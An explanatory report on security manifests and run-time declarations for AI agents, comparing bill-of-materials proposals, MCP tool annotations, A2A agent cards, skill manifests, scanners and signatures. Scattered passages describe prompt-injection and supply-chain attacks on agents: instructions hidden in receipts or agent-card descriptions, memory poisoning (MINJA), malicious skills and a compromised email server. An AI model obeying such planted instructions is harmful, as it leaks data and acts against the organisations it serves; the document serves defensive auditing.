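The risk scores should also be treated with caution. Seven of the 13 agents combined high autonomy with high-risk tools, but only one, AutoGPT with 71 points, was labelled "High". A second formula ranked the agents in a broadly similar order (correlation 0.73) but gave the same label only 46% of the time. Dutta and Moharir recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first and advise against using it as a certificate.

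Dutta and Moharir also scored how well someone could reconstruct an incident. Coding agents averaged 34.6 out of 100 and document-searching agents 21.0. They conclude that many current agents have too little logging for the authority they hold. That is plausible, but a file about an open-source project can't include logging that a company adds when it installs the agent, so the scores probably describe the projects better than they describe any particular installation.

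### Hashes and permissions in the ABOM

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, by Kexin Chu, includes a shorter proposal, the Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM). Chu argues that a software bill of materials (SBOM) leaves out three influences on an agent: model weights, whose behaviour a version number can't fully describe; material loaded at run time, such as prompts; and MCP servers, which can insert instructions into what the model reads.

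An ABOM must include a hash of the system prompt and the prompt's origin. For tools, Chu gives an example entry for an MCP server. An equivalent for the expense system might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "expense-system-mcp",
  "version": "3.2.0",
  "sha256": "7c1e...",
  "permissions": ["read:/policies", "write:/claims"],
  "last_audit": "2026-09-01"
}
```

The permissions line improves on AgBOM because it lists what the tool can read and change, and where. It works best for folders. In an expense system, submitting a claim and approving one would both count as writing to "/claims", so an agent that could only submit claims would have the same entry as one that could also approve them. Such a system needs permissions named after its own actions.

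Customers can't check the weights of a hosted model, so Chu also proposes that the provider issue a certificate tying the model's name to a specific version of its service, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to a cryptographic key. Customers would still have to trust the provider, but they could hold it to a signed commitment, which is more than a version number in a manifest gives them.

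But Chu goes too far in arguing that without an ABOM, attacks like the Postmark incident, in which a compromised MCP server secretly copied outgoing emails to an attacker, are "structurally undetectable". By the survey's own account, somebody eventually detected that attack without an ABOM. An ABOM might have helped sooner if the server's hash had changed and someone had checked it. The permissions line would not have helped, because the server needed permission to send email both before and after the attack.

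### Describing one skill at a time

Many agents gain abilities through skills, which are packages of instructions and code from third parties. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the security company Koi found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 in the marketplace of OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. OpenClaw skills run with all of the agent's system privileges, and publishers don't have to declare what a skill needs.

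Bhardwaj's program, SkillFortify, produces an Agent Skill Bill of Materials (ASBOM) in CycloneDX format. The ASBOM lists a skill's identity, capabilities, dependencies, known vulnerabilities and trust score. Capabilities have four levels: none, read, write and admin. Unusually for such a proposal, the same program also reads the skill's code and instructions, infers which capabilities they use and compares these with the declared ones. If a skill declares that it only reads files but contains a command to delete them, SkillFortify should flag it.

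In a test on 540 generated skills, SkillFortify caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones and raised no false alarms on the 270 harmless ones. Bhardwaj points out that real harmless skills would be a harder test, since they often connect to the network or run other programs for good reasons. The analysis also can't cover commands that a skill assembles only while running. The experiment did not measure the accuracy of the ASBOMs.

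A set of ASBOMs isn't a manifest for the whole agent. If one skill reads private files and another sends data to a website, each looks reasonable alone, but an agent with both could leak the files. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) proposes a SkillBOM that connects skills, software packages and outside services in one record, with a defined link from a skill to a service it uses. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a record for each run of the agent, listing the skills involved, their versions and the decisions to activate them. An investigator could use it to trace a mistake to a particular skill, which an inventory of installed skills wouldn't allow.

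### Declared and observed behaviour in CycloneDX 2.0

CycloneDX 2.0 will let a supplier record both what an agent should do and what people have observed it doing. The idea began with ordinary software. CycloneDX's *Blueprints (ABOM + BOB) Use Cases and Requirements*, a working draft that doesn't mention AI agents, describes an Architectural Bill of Materials (ABOM, the same abbreviation as Chu's proposal) and a Bill of Behaviors. A manufacturer might use the Bill of Behaviors to list the internet addresses that a program normally contacts, so that a customer's security software can treat any other address as suspicious. The same record could also hold the behaviour that people observed.

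The working group noted two difficulties that apply even more strongly to agents. Configuration changes behaviour, so a record has to account for the settings. And if a scan finds no dangerous behaviour, a reader needs to know whether there was none or the scanner could not detect it.

The group planned to introduce blueprints in version 1.7, but CycloneDX promoted other additions in that release, such as patent records. Blueprints are now part of 2.0, and the CycloneDX announcement applies the idea directly to agents. Declared behaviour covers the actions an agent may take, the tools it may call and the points where it needs human approval. Observed behaviour is recorded alongside it. For the expense agent, the declared part might require approval for every claim, while the observed part might include two claims that went through without it, so an auditor could start with those two.

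The announcement is not entirely clear about whether the observations describe the agent or the software it writes. The passage, which is about coding agents, defines observed behaviour as what "the delivered system" does, which sounds like the software. But a sentence later, it says security teams will get a record of what the agent itself "has been seen to do". Buyers of an agent that handles money or email would need a record of the agent's own behaviour.

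CycloneDX also suggests that an agent could produce the record of observed behaviour itself, for a test suite or an independent assessor to verify. That is convenient, but given Gertler and colleagues' warning about relying on an agent's own account, the record's reliability would depend mostly on the verification. Other parts of 2.0 should help, because each finding is to include its method, the location of the evidence, the level of confidence and the party making the claim. A supplier's conclusion can appear beside an auditor's contradictory one, each under its author's name.

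CycloneDX expected Ecma International to approve version 2.0 in December, but does not appear to have released it as of early that month. In August, Ecma still listed the edition that covers version 1.7. The announcement describes the new features without giving field names or permitted values, which will determine how precise an approval rule can be. A buyer writing a contract now can require the fields in 1.7 but should treat those in 2.0 as planned.

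### What the proposals can record about memory

An auditor would want to know what an agent's memory contains, how long the agent keeps it and who can add to it. The proposals cover these points very unevenly.

| Proposal | Contents | Retention | Who can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgBOM | Type, size and location of the store | No field | No field |
| AgentRiskBOM | Sources and sensitivity of the data | Retention policy | Access control, and whether the system logs writes |
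| ABOM | Optional hash of the memory at the start | No field | No field |
| ASBOM | No field | No field | No field |
| CycloneDX 2.0, as announced | Kinds of data the product handles | Duties from collection to disposal | Not mentioned |

The CycloneDX entries come from the standard's planned privacy features. The announcement doesn't mention agents' memory, so a developer would have to apply those features to memory.

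AgBOM's memory fields mostly describe how the agent looks things up, such as its search settings and the size of the window. A store of travel preferences and a store of customers' bank details could have identical entries apart from the free-text description.

The ABOM's hash is more precise, but it stops matching the memory as soon as the agent saves its first note. It also can't show whether that note was a traveller's seat preference or an attacker's instruction. The survey opens with an example of a web document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later. Someone could take a fresh hash after every write, but they would still need a log of the writes to explain each change.

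AgentRiskBOM is clearly the strongest of the five on memory, though its account of who can write to it may still be too simple. Access control normally lists the accounts that can change a store. With an agent, the only such account may be the agent's own, while the text it saves comes from users, websites and other agents. Chu cites an attack called MINJA that planted false memories using only ordinary queries to an agent, with a 98.2% success rate. An entry reading "only the agent can write" would have been true during the attack. A better field would record which sources' text can end up in memory and whether anything checks that text first. AgentRiskBOM's trust labels for the documents an agent retrieves are a start on this.

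None of the proposals includes the notes themselves in the manifest, which is sensible because the notes may contain personal data and change too often for a file that suppliers send to customers. An auditor who needs to read them has to ask for access to the memory store.

### What an approval rule needs

"Approval required" is too vague to test. An auditor needs to know which action needs approval, who approves it, when the rule applies, and what blocks the action until that person agrees. For the expense agent, a company might want a manager's approval only for claims above £500.

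AgBOM, ABOM and ASBOM have no field for any of this. AgentRiskBOM has approval rules and also records whether the system logs approvals, which gives an auditor something to compare the rules with. Dutta and Moharir don't describe a field for the mechanism that enforces a rule, so a reader couldn't tell an enforced limit from an instruction in the system prompt.

The Semantic MCP-BOM in *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) describes the tools an MCP server offers in more detail. It records high-risk parameters, meaning the inputs to a tool that can do the most damage. In the expense system, the amount and the bank account would be obvious candidates. It also records any validation or approval hooks. With this detail, a reviewer could see that the risk in "submit_expense" depends on what the agent enters.

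Developers can already record approval rules in CycloneDX declarations, but only as free text. A supplier could claim that the expense system blocks unapproved submissions above £500 and attach test results as evidence. An auditor who got an unapproved £600 expense through could attach that result as counter-evidence. Software could find the claim and show who disputes it, but could not reliably compare it with another supplier's rule.

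### Extending a standard or writing a new format

The main reasons to extend existing standards are practical. By CycloneDX's count, more than 300 tools already work with its format, and companies have built purchasing and security checks around it. If agents had an unrelated format, those companies would need new software. They would also have to match agent manifests with the SBOMs they already hold, because a flaw in a software library would appear in one system while the agent that uses the library would appear in another.

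Existing software can read an extended file without understanding the extension, though. A vulnerability scanner could process a CycloneDX file with a custom property for approvals, ignore the property and report no problems. The report would be accurate for the libraries, but a hurried buyer might think the scanner had checked the whole agent.

A separate format can be designed around tools and authority. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes such a format for a directory in which people and software can look up agents. Its records have extensions for MCP servers, connections to other agents, prompts with their hashes, test results and diagrams of how several agents work together. The directory is meant to help others find and combine agents, so its priorities differ from those of an audit format. It also has the same problem as the scanner, because basic software ignores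 any extension it doesn't recognise. This is harmless if the extension contains a performance score, but if it contained an approval rule, the software would treat the agent as though no approval were required.

There are also organisational reasons to keep authority in a separate file. Developers usually know which libraries an agent contains, but the customer's administrators decide which accounts it can use, and those decisions may change every week. A supplier may be happy to publish the list of libraries, but a customer would be unwise to publish the authority file, because a list of the agent's credentials and missing approvals would greatly help an attacker.

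The two approaches overlap in practice. Dutta and Moharir want AgentRiskBOM to become a profile that refers to existing bills of materials, with the SBOM remaining the authority on software packages. SkillBOM has its own schema but can import and export both SPDX and CycloneDX. Linked files seem the most workable choice, because each organisation can maintain the part it knows and decide who sees it. Whatever their format, the files need shared definitions of terms such as "approval".

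## Tool descriptions and agent cards read at run time

Suppliers write bills of materials mainly for buyers and security teams. A running agent relies on other declarations to find the tools, skills and other agents it can use. A tool description gives a tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. A registry entry shows where to get the server that offers the tool. An agent card describes one agent to another, and a skill manifest describes an installable skill.

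| Declaration | Author | Reader | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | Developer of the tool's server | The agent's program and its model | The server must check inputs, but nothing in MCP checks the wording or the safety hints |
| Registry entry | Developer of the server | Agent programs and server directories | The registry checks who controls the name, and the package if there is one |
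| Agent card | Company that runs the agent | Other agents | The agent must check logins, but signatures are optional |
| Skill manifest | Author of the skill | The agent's program and its model | A validator can check the format, but support for the list of tools varies by product |

### One tool call, step by step

MCP connects a client, which is part of the agent's harness, to a server, which offers the tools. For example, the expense agent may have to file a hotel bill with the employer's expense server.

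Under earlier versions of MCP, the client and server began with a handshake to agree on a protocol version and exchange their capabilities. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project removed this step in July 2026, and each request now carries that information. The client can still start with a discovery request. The server's reply normally includes its name and version, but Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that the server reports these itself and that clients shouldn't rely on them for security decisions. An auditor who finds the same name and version in a manifest should ask where they came from.

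The client then requests the list of tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows the list to depend on the credentials sent with the request. The expense server might offer only "submit_expense" to an employee's account but add "approve_expense" for a manager's. An auditor using their own account could therefore see different tools than the agent does. The list can also change over time. The server suggests how long clients can reuse it, which is five minutes in the specification's example, and can notify clients that subscribe to changes.

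The client puts the tool definitions into the model's context, and the model decides which tool to use, if any. If it picks "submit_expense", the client sends the server a request like this one, shown without its routine fields:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "submit_expense",
    "arguments": { "amount": 212.40, "category": "hotel" }
  }
}
```

The server files the claim and returns the result. If the server needs more input first, such as a confirmation, it can return a question, and the client repeats the call with the answer. Supabase, a database company, wants to use this feature to confirm queries that would delete data. This is a stronger check than an instruction in the system prompt because the server can refuse to act without an answer. However, the answer comes from the client, so the server cannot verify that a person gave it.

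The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. This is only advice to developers of agent software, and a client that never asks for approval can still call every tool.

### The parts of a tool description

Here is an invented definition for the tool in that exchange:

```json
{
  "name": "submit_expense",
  "title": "Submit an expense claim",
  "description": "Files a claim for one receipt. Use after the user confirms the amount.",
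  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "amount": { "type": "number" },
      "category": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["amount", "category"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": false,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
```

The input schema is the strictest part. MCP requires servers to validate all inputs, so the expense server should reject a claim without an amount. A definition can also include an output schema, which sets the format of the tool's results. The description is free text, so the line about the user's confirmation guides the model but is not enforced.

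The four annotations are optional hints about risk. MCP sets a cautious default for each one that a developer leaves out:

| Annotation | Question it answers | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | Can it destroy something, and not just add to it? | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with an open-ended set of outside parties? | Yes |

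"submit_expense" changes the company's records, so it isn't read-only. It adds a claim without deleting anything, so its developer can fairly mark it as non-destructive. It isn't idempotent, because calling it twice would file two claims. The last hint is "false" because the tool only deals with the company's own expense system.

These answers are reasonable, but they don't show that the tool can cost the company money. A payment to the wrong account is arguably an addition too, since it creates a new record and deletes nothing. An auditor who used destructiveHint to identify dangerous tools could miss the ones that move money.

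### Whether to trust the hints

A server can annotate a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. The specification therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but lets each client decide which servers to trust.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's review of annotations describes an early disagreement over whether clients should use annotations they can't trust. Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, wondered how a client could use a hint that couldn't be trusted. Basil Hosmer wanted clients to ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting clients decide how much weight to give it.

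The hints are most useful where one organisation runs both the agent and the server. A company's client could skip the confirmation for its own read-only tools and show a warning before a destructive one. But according to the review, most clients trust any server that the user has chosen to install. Clients also vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. As of March 2026, none displayed annotations when asking a user to approve a call. Showing them would help, since the hints describe the risks the user is deciding about.

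As with skills, tools that look safe alone can be dangerous together. The software developer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can send information to outsiders. An expense agent would have all three if it could read the shared drive, process receipts from strangers and send email. Even if every tool's annotations were correct, an attacker could hide an instruction in a receipt telling the agent to email the company's files to an outsider.

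Several proposals for new annotations would address this. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote one on trust and sensitivity, based on gaps they found when running MCP in their own products. With such labels, a client could detect when a session combines all three abilities and require approval before anything leaves the company. According to the review, however, an annotation that is useful only when it's true needs to be a contract, enforced by something other than a hint. An auditor can still test a hint, for example by calling a tool marked read-only and checking whether anything changed.

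### Registry entries

Agent programs can find public servers through the Model Context Protocol's official registry, which is still in preview. A server's developer submits an entry in a standard JSON format. One example in the protocol's documentation is for a server that manages Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The entry has a name, title, description, version and package, but it doesn't list the server's tools. A reader would have to run the server or study its code to learn which tools it has.

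The registry checks that the developer controls the namespace in the server's name, for instance by having them log in to the matching GitHub account. If the entry points to a downloadable package, the registry also checks who owns the package. But according to the Model Context Protocol documentation, it doesn't check that the developer controls the address of a remote server, which runs on its operator's machines. A developer could therefore publish an entry under their own name that sends agents to somebody else's server.

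The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project doesn't let developers change a version's registry entry after publication, so they must publish a new version to correct it. This works well for packages, because an entry can identify the exact contents by their hash. It gives less assurance about a remote server, whose operator could change the tools behind an address while the entry stays the same. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that about half of the registry's 24,135 servers were available only remotely by 22 August 2026.

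### A random sample of MCP servers

Afsar also tested how many published servers work. Earlier researchers had mostly studied popular servers, or had repaired broken ones until they ran. Afsar drew 400 at random from 7,258 active servers that users install through npm, a public repository of JavaScript packages, and run on their own machines. A test program launched each server once, without credentials or repairs.

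Only 195 of the 400 servers (48.8%) completed a handshake. Of the rest, 150 failed to start properly, 53 needed credentials and two had unavailable packages. The share of usable servers is probably somewhat higher, because some may have failed for temporary reasons and others would work with a login. A server that supported only the July version of MCP would also have failed, though few developers are likely to have dropped the old handshake within a month. Even so, a registry entry is weak evidence that a server works.

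None of the 2,766 tools on the 195 servers had a fatal error in its input schema, but 58.8% had no safety annotation. Developers probably notice a broken schema quickly because calls fail, while a missing annotation doesn't break anything. Of the 194 servers with at least one tool, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. This suggests that developers make one decision about annotations for the whole server and don't weigh each tool's risk.

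Afsar had used the same program on a hand-picked set of 24 reference and popular servers. In that set, 16 servers (66.7%) completed a handshake, and 41.5% of tools had no annotations. Afsar concludes that hand-picked samples make the MCP ecosystem look healthier than it is. This is plausible, since well-known servers tend to have more careful developers, but the size of the difference is uncertain. With only 16 working servers, a single large one could have changed the 41.5% figure substantially if these servers also annotated either all of their tools or none.

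The random sample covered only locally run npm servers, which made up 30.7% of the registry, so the results may not hold for remote servers. Afsar also checked only whether annotations were present, not whether they were correct. Missing annotations are still a practical problem for auditors, because under MCP's defaults, a weather lookup and a tool that deletes files look equally dangerous if neither has annotations. The auditor then has to find another way to decide which to test first.

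### Agent cards

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets agents from different companies pass work to each other. A travel-booking agent might use it to send the receipts from a trip to an expense agent. Its software would first fetch the expense agent's card, a JSON file that the agent's operator normally publishes at a fixed location on its website.

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the card a "self-describing manifest for an agent". Every card must have a name, a description, a version and the addresses where the agent accepts requests. It must also give the formats the agent can handle and the agent's skills. In an agent card, a skill is a description of something the agent can do, unlike the installable packages of the same name. One for the expense agent might look like this:

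```json
{
  "id": "file-claim",
  "name": "File an expense claim",
  "description": "Reads receipts and submits a claim",
  "tags": ["expenses", "travel"],
  "examples": ["Claim back my trip to Leeds"]
}
```

The specification describes skills as things the agent "is likely to succeed at", which is much looser than a list of what the agent may do. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, points out that skills have no defined semantics. To match a task to an agent, a company has to use a model or write its own rules. An auditor comparing two agents' cards would have the same difficulty.

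The card has no standard fields for the agent's model, tools, memory or approval rules. A2A's designers wanted to let companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work. That makes commercial sense, but it means the card omits most of what an auditor needs. For instance, an A2A agent can pause a task to request a person's approval before a destructive action, but the card doesn't list which actions cause a pause, so the client may find out only when the agent pauses.

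Authentication is the most firmly enforced part of the card. The operator can list the login methods the agent accepts, and the agent must then authenticate every request accordingly. This controls who can give the agent work, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with its own accounts. Some agents also have an extended card for logged-in clients. It may include extra skills, which an auditor who read only the public card could miss.

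Operators can choose whether to sign their cards, and the specification only recommends that clients check a signature before trusting a card. Ghumare relays two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. A client that checks for the original operator's signature would detect the change. In the other, the card's description or examples contain instructions aimed at the model that reads them. A signature wouldn't help if the attacker had written and signed the card, so the client still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

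### Skill manifests

An installable skill is a folder with at least one file, SKILL.md, which contains the skill's manifest and its instructions. A manifest for a skill that handles travel claims might read:

```yaml
name: travel-expenses
description: Files travel claims. Use when the user mentions receipts or a business trip.
allowed-tools: Read submit_expense
```

Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a name and description for each skill. Optional fields cover the licence, the software or network access the skill needs, the tools it may use, and any extra information the author wants to add. When an agent starts, it loads the names and descriptions of all its skills, at about 100 tokens each. It loads a skill's full instructions only when it decides to use that skill, and it opens scripts and other files as needed. This saves space in the model's context, but the agent has to choose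 a skill before reading most of it.

The specification defines the "allowed-tools" field as a list of pre-approved tools, and marks it as experimental because support varies between products. According to Claude with Skills, a tutorial for users of Anthropic's Claude, the field only determines which tools skip the permission prompt. Claude can still use other tools, but it has to ask first. In a product that works this way, the last line of the example would let the agent submit claims without asking anyone, though an auditor might misread it as a restriction.

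The specification's validator checks only the manifest's format and naming, so a skill with the description "Files travel claims" would pass even if one of its scripts also uploaded the receipts to a stranger's website.

### Why a good description can be poor evidence

Developers write tool descriptions to help a model choose the right tool and fill in its inputs. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how well developers do this. They collected 10,831 MCP servers from GitHub and several public directories, then paired each tool's description with its code. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to compare the two and sort the problems into categories. The final list has 18 types of defect, grouped under accuracy, functionality, completeness and conciseness.

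The most common defect was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. In another 3,449 cases the description gave an input the wrong meaning, and in 3,093 it omitted what the tool returns. These counts are approximate, and the paper variously describes them as cases, servers and tools, so its headline figure that 73% of servers have repeated names is less certain than it looks. A repeated name also isn't necessarily an error. MCP recommends unique names only within a server, and suggests that clients add a prefix to tell apart two tools named "search". The judgements about code also depend on a model that was already dated in 2026.

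Wang and colleagues then tested whether the defects affect a model's choices. For 10 types of server, they generated descriptions that did well or badly under each heading, without changing the code. GPT-4o-mini chose among the tools for 100 requests per server type. Describing functionality clearly, including what the tool does and when to use it, raised the selection rate from 6.2% to 17.8%. Accuracy added 8.8 percentage points and completeness 5.9. In a separate test among servers that did the same job, the server whose description met the proposed standard was chosen 72% of the time, against a baseline of 20%. The researchers gave the tools random names to isolate the effect of the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't measure the harm from repeated names.

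Developers who want models to choose their tools therefore have a strong incentive to explain when to use them, but less incentive to list side effects, which come under completeness and matter a great deal to an auditor. The accuracy result needs careful interpretation because the model had no access to the code and couldn't directly check which descriptions were accurate. It probably responded to precise wording, and a precise but false description might have worked just as well.

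Even a perfect description of "submit_expense" would leave out much of what an auditor needs. The expense server's developer writes the description without knowing which account a particular agent will use, what other tools the agent has or whether its harness asks for approval. These facts are about the whole agent, and only the company that set it up can record them.

The wording also affects the agent's behaviour. If the developer changed "Use after the user confirms the amount" to "Use whenever a receipt arrives", the model might start submitting claims sooner, even though the tool's code stayed the same. An auditor investigating a claim from March would need the description the model received then, so the agent's program has to save that text in case the server later replaces it.

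Run-time declarations have the advantage of being current, while a supplier's manifest may be months old. An auditor who requests the tool list with the agent's own credentials can see what the server offers the agent today, and can then investigate any tool missing from the manifest. MCP calls also pass through both the client and the server, so if each keeps its own log, the auditor can look for calls that appear in only one.

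## Generating, signing and updating a manifest

A manifest's reliability depends partly on how a company produces it. The company can do so by asking people to fill in the fields, by scanning the agent's code and configuration, or by observing the agent on the machine where it runs. Each method covers facts that the others miss.

| Method | What it can find about the expense agent | What it misses |
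|---|---|---|
| People fill in the fields | Its purpose, its owner and the reason for each permission | Anything the author forgot or never knew, and later changes |
| A program scans code and configuration | Libraries, model names, prompts, and tools named in the files | Tools that a server offers only at run time, and permissions set in other systems |
| A program observes the running system | Processes, connected servers and tool calls | Anything the agent could do but didn't do during the observation |

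### Fields that people fill in

Some facts in a manifest have to come from a person. The expense agent's code probably doesn't reveal which department owns the agent or why claims above £500 need a manager. But handwritten entries depend on the author's memory and honesty. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about model cards, which developers write about their own models and outsiders usually can't verify.

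Software can fill in parts of a manifest. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici et al., 2026) describes a program that does this for SPDX files about AI models. It copies training settings and test results from MLflow, a tool that logs training runs. For the descriptive fields, a small language model reads the project's code and documentation and writes a summary. The researchers tried the program on eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields it produced. They rated 59% perfect and another 32% good, with only minor details missing. Fields copied from the logs were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details or lost track of long files.

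This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the tool's own developers did the grading. They also added MLflow to the eight projects, so a company without training logs should expect weaker results. The field for a model's limitations was particularly difficult to fill in because the answer often isn't in the project's files. If nobody has tested the receipt reader on faded thermal paper, no generator can detect from the code that the reader misreads such receipts. Information that developers don't publish is also missing from the generated files. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) gives an average score of 54 out of 100 for files generated from models on Hugging Face, a public model library.

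### Scanning for software packages

A scanner reads a project's files and lists the components they reference. For software libraries, the best source is a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs, including packages that other packages depend on.

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used SBOM generators on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects. They created a fresh lockfile for each project and measured what share of its packages each generator reported.

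| Generator | JavaScript | Rust | Without a lockfile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% | Empty SBOM |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% | Empty SBOM |
| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% | Installs the packages to list them (JavaScript), or finds 3.2% (Rust) |

The JavaScript figures are low mostly because Syft and Trivy are designed to leave out development packages, such as testing tools, which normally don't ship with the finished product. In one project, Syft reported all 2,249 production packages and none of the 4,930 development ones. But it included development packages in projects that used a different package manager. Because of a bug, Trivy still listed some packages after excluding the package that needed them.

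A buyer who cares only about the finished product might reasonably prefer the shorter list, but would need to know which kind of list they had. According to Prado and colleagues, neither CycloneDX nor SPDX precisely defines which dependencies belong in an SBOM. This may also help explain why *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found much better results for Syft and Trivy, which both fully matched the lockfiles.

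The empty SBOMs are more worrying, because a reader who followed CISA's approach and ruled out flaws in unlisted components would conclude that the product has no known flaws.

None of the three generators filled in the supplier of any component. *Beyond Compliance* (Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues, 2026) studied 10,000 popular GitHub repositories in ten programming languages and found the same gap in the SBOMs that GitHub generates. None of these SBOMs fully met NTIA's minimum requirements, because the supplier was missing. A person may have to add the supplier.

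### cdxgen's rules for agent files

cdxgen, the generator from the CycloneDX project, also looks for files that give instructions to AI agents, such as skill files. It has seven audit rules for them:

| Rule | What triggers a warning | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| AGT-001 | Hidden characters, which can conceal instructions from a human reviewer | Medium |
| AGT-002 | A public MCP server with no sign of a login | High |
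| AGT-003 | A mention of MCP servers or packages that the bill of materials doesn't otherwise declare | Medium |
| AGT-004 | A tunnel that opens a local MCP server to outside connections | High |
| AGT-005 | An unofficial MCP package | Medium |
| AGT-006 | A key, token or similar secret written into the file | Critical |
| AGT-007 | An agent or skill file in the bill of materials for finished software | Medium |

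AGT-003 is the most useful for an audit because it compares the agent's instructions with the inventory. For example, cdxgen would warn the reviewer if the expense agent's instruction file directed it to use the expense server but the bill of materials listed no MCP software.

Despite its name, the rule applies only if the bill of materials contains no MCP packages and no MCP services found in the source code. If the scan had found a calendar server, the warning would not have appeared, even though the expense server was still missing. An auditor should therefore compare the servers name by name.

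AGT-002 has a similar weakness. It checks whether the file contains signs of a login, such as a mention of a token, but a file can mention a token even if the server accepts requests from anyone. The rules are useful for deciding where to look, but a clean result is weak evidence that the agent's connections are safe.

### Four scanners on the same agents

Agent frameworks make scanning harder because they hide important connections in ordinary-looking code. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that can hand work to a second agent, which can send email with a person's approval. The paper's scanner, also called AgentFlow, uses knowledge of five frameworks to link each agent to its model, prompt, tools, memory and approval rules.

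The researchers ran AgentFlow and three existing generators on the same 100 agent projects. The table shows how many entries of each kind the generators produced:

| Generator | Agents | Models | Tools and other capabilities | Memory stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusera | None | 236 | None | None |
| Cisco | 17 | 90 | 4 | 3 |
| Drako | 141 | 201 | 194 | None |
| AgentFlow | 784 | 260 | 565 | 37 |

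AgentFlow also recorded 1,008 links, such as those showing which agent can use which tool. Cisco's generator recorded 22, and the other two recorded none that tied an agent to its parts. Without these links, an auditor could learn that a project contains an email tool but not which agent can use it.

These are counts of entries, so a longer list could contain more mistakes. Trusera's files had the most entries, 3,615, but identified no agents or tools. AgentFlow's developers also ran the comparison themselves, and they drew all 100 projects from the frameworks AgentFlow supports. Still, the differences are large enough that an auditor should ask which generator produced a manifest before concluding anything from a missing tool.

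Even a good code scan can't find everything. In a related test, Wang and colleagues examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged for a particular security risk, and found nine risks it had missed. One cause was that some programs choose their tools while running. The expense agent could have the same problem, since its code might contain only the expense server's address, and the server's tool list can depend on the agent's login.

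### Discovery from a running system

Observation can fill some of these gaps. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a detector for unapproved agents on company computers. A running agent often appears as a tree of processes, in which the main program has started its MCP servers and they drive command lines and browsers. The detector also reads the configuration files in the user's profile, which list the agent's servers even when the agent isn't running. It doesn't read configuration files inside project folders, so it misses servers declared only there.

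Another open-source program, agent-bom, reads the settings of many AI products and can run a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers. In its diagrams, a dashed line marks a connection as modelled, which means the program inferred it from the configuration but did not observe it. The dashed line helps an auditor avoid mistaking a connection that might exist for one that the agent has used.

A proxy could record when the expense agent called "submit_expense" and which other tools the server offered at the time, but not whether a manager then approved the claim inside the expense system. A week of observation in June would also miss a tool that the agent uses only for the annual accounts.

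The best manifest would therefore combine all three methods and record which one supplied each entry. cdxgen already does something like this for packages. It assigns a confidence of 1.0 to a package from a lockfile, 0.7 to one from the developer's list of requirements and 0.25 to one it guessed from a file name. A similar label on tools would help an auditor decide what to check first.

### What a signature proves

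A digital signature depends on a hash of the signed file. Changing even one letter of the file changes the hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. To sign a manifest, a supplier calculates its hash and processes it with a private key that nobody else should have. The buyer calculates the hash again and uses the supplier's public key to check that the signature matches. The check fails if someone has changed the approval entry from "required" to "automatic" since the manifest was signed.

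AgentBOM, an open-source scanner that reads an agent's code without running it, offers a real example. Its package on the Python repository PyPI comes with a signed statement. A simplified version looks like this:

```json
{
  "subject": [{
    "name": "ai_agentbom-0.5.1.tar.gz",
    "digest": { "sha256": "5b24633b6e8d..." }
  }],
  "predicateType": "PyPI publish attestation"
}
```

The "subject" identifies the package by its hash. The accompanying details identify the GitHub project, the exact version of its code and the automated process that published the package. A public log also holds an entry for the signature. Anyone who downloads the package can check that it came from that process and that nobody has altered it since.

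The statement provides no evidence that AgentBOM's scans are accurate or that its code is harmless. On the page for agent-bom, which has its own signed statements, PyPI warns that it distributes packages and does not audit them.

The same limits apply to a signed manifest. A valid signature proves that whoever held the key signed this exact file. If the expense system was already accepting claims without approval when the supplier signed "approval required", the entry is false but the signature is still valid. Someone who stole the supplier's key could also produce valid signatures. Last year's manifest still passes the signature check, so a buyer has to check the version and date too. Even so, a signature is useful in a dispute because the supplier can't easily deny having made the claim.

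### Signed records of builds and training

PyPI's statement uses a format from in-toto, a framework for signing records of each step in making software. Each record lists the hashes of the step's input and output files. If the packaging step used a different file from the one the build step produced, the hashes won't match, and an investigator knows where to look for tampering.

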